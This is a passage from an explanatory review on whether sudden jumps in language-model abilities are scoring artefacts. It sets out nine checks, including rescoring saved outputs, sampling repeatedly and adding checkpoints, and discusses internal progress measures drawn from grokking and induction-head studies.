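Partial credit would make the split harder to see. The wrong question about the unicorn has four of its seven words in the right place, which gives it a per-token accuracy of 0.57, so a model that had perfectly learned the wrong rule would appear to be more than halfway to learning the right one. Zhao and colleagues still found the split when they used log-likelihood, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the runs formed a single cluster.

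### Clusters that accuracy hid

A continuous score can reveal clusters that an all-or-nothing score conceals. To test larger models without training each one from scratch, Zhao and colleagues replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, with random values. They then continued training on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Each seed produced different random values, so the seeds stood in for separate training runs.

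With 80 seeds per mixture, almost every run of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero when MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture. This was well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because the models did not answer in the required format. At 10 per cent MMLU questions, one group of runs stayed near zero and another scored 25 per cent or more. Above 20 per cent, all runs scored around or above the guessing level. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level in every run with only 10 per cent MMLU questions.

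The log-likelihood of the correct answers also showed clusters at 10 per cent, and the same statistical test supported them. At 5 per cent, accuracy put nearly all the runs in one group at zero, but log-likelihood separated them into several. It also separated runs of the larger model that had similar accuracies. These extra clusters are less certain, since Zhao and colleagues report no test for them and used only 20 seeds per mixture for the larger model. But they count against the idea that continuous scores always smooth away apparent jumps.

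The distribution of overall training loss across 80 seeds had a single smooth peak. A developer who compared only that loss would have had no sign that only some of the models could follow the answer format.

### Timing within a run

Zhao and colleagues used either very small models or partly reset versions of larger ones, and a reset model may relearn an old skill differently from how a new model learns it. They also mostly compared final scores across model sizes and training mixtures. Two clusters of final scores could result from a sudden change during each successful run or from runs that separate slowly over thousands of steps.

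Baherwani and colleagues fill part of this gap with their Pythia experiments, which showed sharp rises in the probability of the correct token within single training runs. Their main analysis used one prompt per task because the rise came at slightly different times for different prompts, and averaging over many prompts would have made it look more gradual.

They also tested whether a change in attention could account for the rise. They replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads in the checkpoint just before the rise with those from the checkpoint just after it. This recovered most of the improvement in the probability of the correct token, with the rest of the earlier model unchanged.

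In a simpler experiment, they trained one-layer models to compute 16 output bits, each from three of 16 input bits. The loss on a single bit stayed flat and then dropped as the model learned where to attend for that bit. Models trained with different seeds learned the bits in different orders and at different times, so averaging over bits or seeds would blur the drops. These results come from models with fewer than a billion parameters and simple skills such as repeating a pattern. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that a token's loss fell at similar times in three independent runs. Their comparison used selected tokens from ordinary text, so it doesn't show how consistent the timing would be for a whole skill such as unscrambling a sentence.

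## How to check whether a reported jump is a scoring artefact

One learning curve is rarely enough to tell whether a model improved steadily or in a jump, because exact match can make steady progress look like a jump and averaging can hide real jumps. The nine checks below are ordered roughly from least to most work. The first three need only saved outputs, while most of the others need more test items, more checkpoints or new training runs. The checks work for the checkpoints of one run and, with small changes, for a series of models of different sizes.

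### 1. Fix the meaning of timing

The onset, the half-rise point and the steepest point of the same run can be far apart, so researchers should choose one before they see the curves. They should also choose the score, the baseline and the horizontal axis, and decide how large a rise counts as a jump. In this section's examples, a jump is a rise of at least 0.1 between neighbouring checkpoints that makes up more than half of the total rise.

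Choosing the definition in advance stops anyone from picking the one that gives the most dramatic date, but the chosen definition may not suit every purpose. A developer who needs reliable output cares about when the score reaches 0.9, while someone watching for a dangerous ability cares about the onset.

### 2. Save the outputs and rescore them

When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic, they kept the outputs fixed, so any difference between the curves had to come from the score. To do the same, researchers need to save each checkpoint's prompts and outputs, along with the probability the model gives to each target token when they supply the correct earlier tokens.

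If the jump remains under a continuous score, such as the average probability of the correct token, all-or-nothing scoring did not create it. If it disappears under partial credit, the result is harder to interpret, because the partial-credit score may measure something easier than the task. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all.

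Zhao also recommends scoring easy and hard items separately. Suppose half the test sentences are easy and half are hard. If exact match falls from 0.60 to 0.40 on the easy sentences while rising from 0 to 0.20 on the hard ones, the average stays at 0.30. When the score on the easy sentences recovers, the average rises, and the model appears to have only just begun learning.

Zhao also suggests removing any solved examples from the prompt. A jump that occurs only with solved examples may reflect a new ability to work out the task from examples, and the model may already have been able to do the task itself for some time.

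### 3. Compare exact match with the product of conditional accuracies

Suppose every target has eight tokens and researchers test a model at four evenly spaced checkpoints. The table shows three invented cases:

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: per-token accuracy | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Case A: exact match | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
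| Case B: per-token accuracy | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Case B: exact match | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Case C: per-token accuracy | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Case C: exact match | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

In Cases A and B, the model is equally accurate on all eight tokens and its errors are independent, so the exact-match score is the per-token accuracy raised to the eighth power.

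In Case A, per-token accuracy rises by 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, while exact match rises by 0.05, 0.21 and 0.39. The last rise in exact match is 59 per cent of its total rise, which counts as a jump under the rule above. The largest rise in per-token accuracy is only 44 per cent of its total. The whole exact-match curve follows arithmetically from per-token accuracy, so the jump is a scoring artefact.

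In Case B, both scores jump between checkpoints 2 and 3, with 87 per cent of the total rise in per-token accuracy and 65 per cent of the total rise in exact match occurring there. The formula predicts exact match perfectly here too, so calling a jump an artefact requires both a good fit and a per-token curve without jumps.

In Case C, partial credit hides the change. Per-token accuracy is the same at checkpoints 2 and 3, so the formula predicts an exact match of 0.30 at both, but the observed scores are 0.06 and 0.58. In 100 sentences, the model gets 112 tokens wrong at each checkpoint. At checkpoint 2 the errors are spread over 94 sentences, about 1.2 in each, and at checkpoint 3 they are concentrated in 42 sentences, about 2.7 in each. The model might have gone from a method that nearly always gets one word wrong to one that solves most sentences but loses its place in the others. The cause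 could also be trivial, such as a missing full stop. Reading a few dozen outputs would help to identify it.

To make this comparison with real outputs, researchers can give the model the correct text before each position in every test sentence, measure accuracy at each position and multiply these accuracies. If exact match is higher than this product, the errors cluster in the same sentences, and if it is lower, they are spread across different ones.

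Researchers can also measure accuracy at each position using only the sentences that are still perfect at that point. The product of these conditional accuracies always equals exact match, so it can't test independence, but the individual values show where sentences first go wrong. In Case C, their geometric mean jumps from 0.70 to 0.93 between checkpoints 2 and 3, a change that per-token accuracy doesn't show.

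### 4. Enlarge the test or sample repeatedly

At the exact-match rate of 0.004 in Cases A and B, a test of 100 sentences would usually give a score of zero. To measure a rate this low, researchers can write more test sentences or sample many answers to each one.

In PassUntil, Hu and colleagues sample answers until r are right, then estimate the success rate as r/K, where K is the number of draws. If r = 2 and the second success comes on the 400th draw, the estimate is 0.005. The corrected formula gives about half that, which shows how uncertain an estimate from two successes is. If none of 100,000 draws succeeds, the true rate is probably below 3 in 100,000.

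They tested the method by predicting the success rates of a model with 2.4 billion parameters from those of models with 30 million to 1.5 billion. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they predicted a success rate of 0.05987 and observed 0.05990. That 0.05 per cent error was the smallest of the four errors. The others were 1.7, 2.9 and 19 per cent, with the largest on the emoji film test.

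Hu and colleagues made these predictions by fitting a separate curve to each question, because a small model may always solve the easy questions and almost never the hard ones. For questions with too few successes, they used the loss on the reference answer as a guide. Fitting one curve to the whole test instead gave errors of about 9 to 21 per cent.

A model sampled many times can also get the right answer by chance. Hu and colleagues removed films with titles such as "it" from the emoji test because a model could easily produce a common word by luck. In unscrambling, a random order of eight different words is right about once in 40,320 attempts, so 100,000 random orders would contain two or three correct answers on average. An estimated rate of 0.00002 on this task is therefore no evidence of learning.

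Sampling is unnecessary if only one sequence of tokens counts as correct. In that case, multiplying the probabilities the model gives to the target's tokens yields the model's exact success rate under sampling. Hu and colleagues couldn't rely on this, because a programming problem has many solutions and even the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. For example, GPT-4's tokenizer can represent "123" in at least three ways.

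A larger test or repeated sampling can reveal slow improvement in a section of the curve that looked flat only because the test was too coarse to detect it. This doesn't show that the later rise was gradual, because the success rate could climb slowly from 0.00001 to 0.001 and then jump to 0.5.

### 5. Vary the target length

If target length produces the jump, shorter targets should remove it. In Case A, two-token targets would score 0.25, 0.49, 0.72 and 0.90. These gains shrink from one checkpoint to the next, while the gains for eight-token targets grow. In Case B, two-token targets would score 0.25, 0.26, 0.81 and 0.90, so the jump between the second and third checkpoints remains.

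Short and long sentences can differ in content as well as length, as they did in Lubana and colleagues' artificial language. Scoring only the first two, four or six tokens of the same saved outputs varies the length without changing the sentences, and also helps to locate the jump. If the jump appears only when the scored part includes the sixth token, the model probably learned something needed for that token. But early tokens may be easier than late ones, so a weaker jump on the first few tokens doesn't prove that length caused the jump on the whole sentence.

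### 6. Add checkpoints around the jump

Case B has no measurements between checkpoints 2 and 3. If the checkpoints are 10,000 steps apart, per-token accuracy could have risen steadily by about 0.04 every 1,000 steps. To check, researchers can restart training from checkpoint 2 and save the model every 500 steps. To repeat the original run, they also need the internal state of the training algorithm and the order of the training data.

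For a series of models, the equivalent is to train models of intermediate sizes. Schaeffer and colleagues list too few large models as one of three causes of apparent jumps, along with an unsuitable score and too small a test.

More checkpoints can show that an apparent jump was gradual. If the rise still looks sharp, stating how many steps it took is more informative than calling it discontinuous, for example "from 0.51 to 0.90 within 500 steps, after 20,000 steps with almost no change". Comparing closely spaced checkpoints also requires a large test set. With 1,000 sentences, an exact-match score of 0.30 is uncertain by about 0.03 either way, which could hide a small step or create the appearance of one.

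### 7. Subtract what grammar alone would earn

In the earlier example, "the old cat sat quietly on my mat", suppose a model knows which part of speech belongs in each position but has to guess the order of "the" and "my" and the order of "cat" and "mat". It always gets four words right and averages two more, so its expected per-token accuracy is 0.75, and it gets the whole sentence right one time in four. On sentences like this, the exact match of 0.27 at checkpoint 3 in Case A is barely above the 0.25 expected from knowing grammar alone.

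The choice of baseline also changes when the model appears to learn. The final per-token accuracy in Case A is 0.95. If the baseline is a random order, which scores 0.125, the halfway value is 0.54, and the model reaches it between checkpoints 1 and 2. If the baseline is grammar alone, the halfway value is 0.85, which the model reaches at checkpoint 3.

Researchers can estimate the grammar baseline without training another model by shuffling the words that share a part of speech within each target and scoring the result. This baseline won't account for other shortcuts, such as choosing "cat" over "mat" as the subject of "sat" because it is the more common subject.

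Models can also learn partial solutions unrelated to grammar. When Gopalani and Hu trained small models to put a sequence into a specified order, the models first learned to write the right items in the wrong order. Such output would earn full marks on a score that only checks whether the required words are present.

### 8. Repeat the run with other seeds

A jump in one run may not occur in the next, as Zhao and colleagues found on their counting task. Using the same seed at every model size doesn't make the comparison fairer, because the starting parameters it gives a small model and a large one have no meaningful relation.

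Researchers should run the earlier checks on each seed before averaging. If all five of five runs jump, the true share of runs that jump could still be as low as 55 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If all ten of ten jump, the lower limit is 74 per cent. Researchers can use Hartigan's dip test, as Zhao and colleagues did, to check whether final scores form separate groups. It measures how far the scores depart from the closest single-peaked distribution. With only a handful of seeds, the test is unlikely to detect two groups.

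Repeating a training run shows how often a jump occurs and how much its timing varies. It doesn't show whether the jump is an artefact, because an unsuitable score distorts every run in the same way. Developers can rarely afford to train the largest models more than once, so a claim about when the jump occurs in one of these models applies only to that run.

### 9. Report the change point with its uncertainty

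A date such as "step 12,400" is more precise than most experiments justify. Bootstrapping is a simple way to estimate the uncertainty. Researchers draw a new test set at random from the existing items, allowing repeats, and recalculate the date. They do this perhaps 1,000 times and report the range of the middle 95 per cent of the results. To include the variation between training runs, they resample the seeds as well. The range should be at least as wide as the gap between the checkpoints on either side of the change.

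In Case A, the half-rise point for exact match is between checkpoints 3 and 4. Sampling error would put it before checkpoint 3 roughly one time in ten with 100 test sentences, but almost never with 1,000.

Change-point software usually reports a change point even when the curve is smooth, so its output is not evidence of a jump. A good test is to simulate a model that improves as smoothly as in Case A, with the same number of test sentences and checkpoints as the real data, and apply the same method. If the method finds a jump in a third of these simulations, finding one in the real data is weak evidence of a real jump.

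### Measurements inside the network

Researchers can also look for change without scoring the output. An internal progress measure is a number, calculated from the model's parameters or internal activity, that tracks how far a mechanism has developed. This number doesn't depend on whether the output matches a target, so exact-match scoring can't have caused a change in it.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) gave an early demonstration using parities. The network receives a string of bits and must predict whether the number of ones among a few relevant bits is odd or even. If three of 50 bits are relevant, there are 19,600 possible sets. A network that used only two of the right bits would still be correct just half the time, because the third bit reverses the answer half the time, so the task itself gives almost no partial credit.

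In experiments by Barak and colleagues, loss and accuracy stayed flat for a long time and then improved abruptly, while the largest change in any one parameter since the start of training grew steadily. Parameters can also move when there is nothing to learn, so they also trained on noise, and this measure behaved differently there.

They also ruled out that the network was finding the answer by random search. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million runs did. For a simplified network, they proved that an abrupt change is unavoidable. As the number of bits grows, this network spends nearly all of its training time with an error rate of at least 49 per cent.

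In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small Transformer had learned to add two numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. They trained it repeatedly on 30 per cent of the possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The trained network represented numbers as positions on circles and added them by rotation, using waves of five frequencies. Removing any of the five made its predictions much worse, while removing all other frequencies slightly improved them.

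This gave Nanda and colleagues two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with those five removed. The network memorised the training pairs by about epoch 1,400. From then until epoch 9,400, its ordinary training and test losses were flat, but restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose. The network was therefore relying increasingly on the general method, even for pairs it had memorised. Test loss fell suddenly only after epoch 9,400, as the network lost its memorised solution.

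Gopalani and Hu studied the loss plateau in models that, like Lubana and colleagues' model, get fresh data at every step. In their main task, the model receives 16 numbers and has to copy the first, then write the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. It learned to copy the first number early. If it got that position right and guessed the rest, its per-token accuracy would be about 0.12, twice the chance level, although it couldn't yet add.

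Their progress measure is the share of attention that falls on the input numbers needed for each output. It rose from near 0 to about 0.8 over training and was already rising between steps 50 and 150, when the loss hardly changed.

To test whether attention controlled the timing, they multiplied attention to the right positions by ten from the start of training, and the model learned sooner. Halving it delayed learning. The loss plateau disappeared when they gave a new model the embeddings and attention weights of a trained one and trained the remaining layers from scratch. Supplying the trained embeddings or the trained feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, did not remove it. These results are much stronger evidence than a measure that starts to rise before the jump, since many things change during training and some will change just before the jump by coincidence.

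Barez and colleagues report that other researchers have found similar changes in larger tasks. In a separate 2025 study of how models learn facts, Zucchet and colleagues found that the attention mechanisms for recall formed during a plateau, before performance improved rapidly. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads, which are parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and use what followed it to predict the next one. These heads formed within a narrow stretch of training, as the models became sharply better at using earlier text. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make the heads easier to form, the improvement came earlier.

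These measures have a serious limit as warnings. Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know which five frequencies to track, and Gopalani and Hu needed to know the ideal attention pattern. Barez and colleagues find that nearly all the evidence of this kind comes from researchers studying a mechanism after training and then looking for it in earlier checkpoints. A fairer test would be to choose a measure on one run and use it to predict when the jump will occur in another. An internal measure can also have a threshold of its own, as the original measure of BERT's attention did.

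### Gradual progress inside, sudden change outside

Nanda and colleagues attribute their network's sudden improvement to gradual changes in its mechanisms. This explains the jump but doesn't make it a scoring artefact. At epoch 9,000, the general method was largely in place, yet the network still failed on most new sums. By epoch 14,000, it got nearly all of them right. Each answer was a single token, so scoring didn't require the network to get many tokens right at once, and the test loss also fell suddenly.

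A sudden change in behaviour doesn't require a sudden change in any one part of the model. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which many attention heads slowly became more like induction heads, and their combined effect produced a sharp improvement. Failing to find a part that changed abruptly therefore doesn't show that the improvement is unreal.

The mechanism and the behaviour can therefore have different dates, about 8,000 epochs apart in Nanda and colleagues' network, and both are worth reporting.
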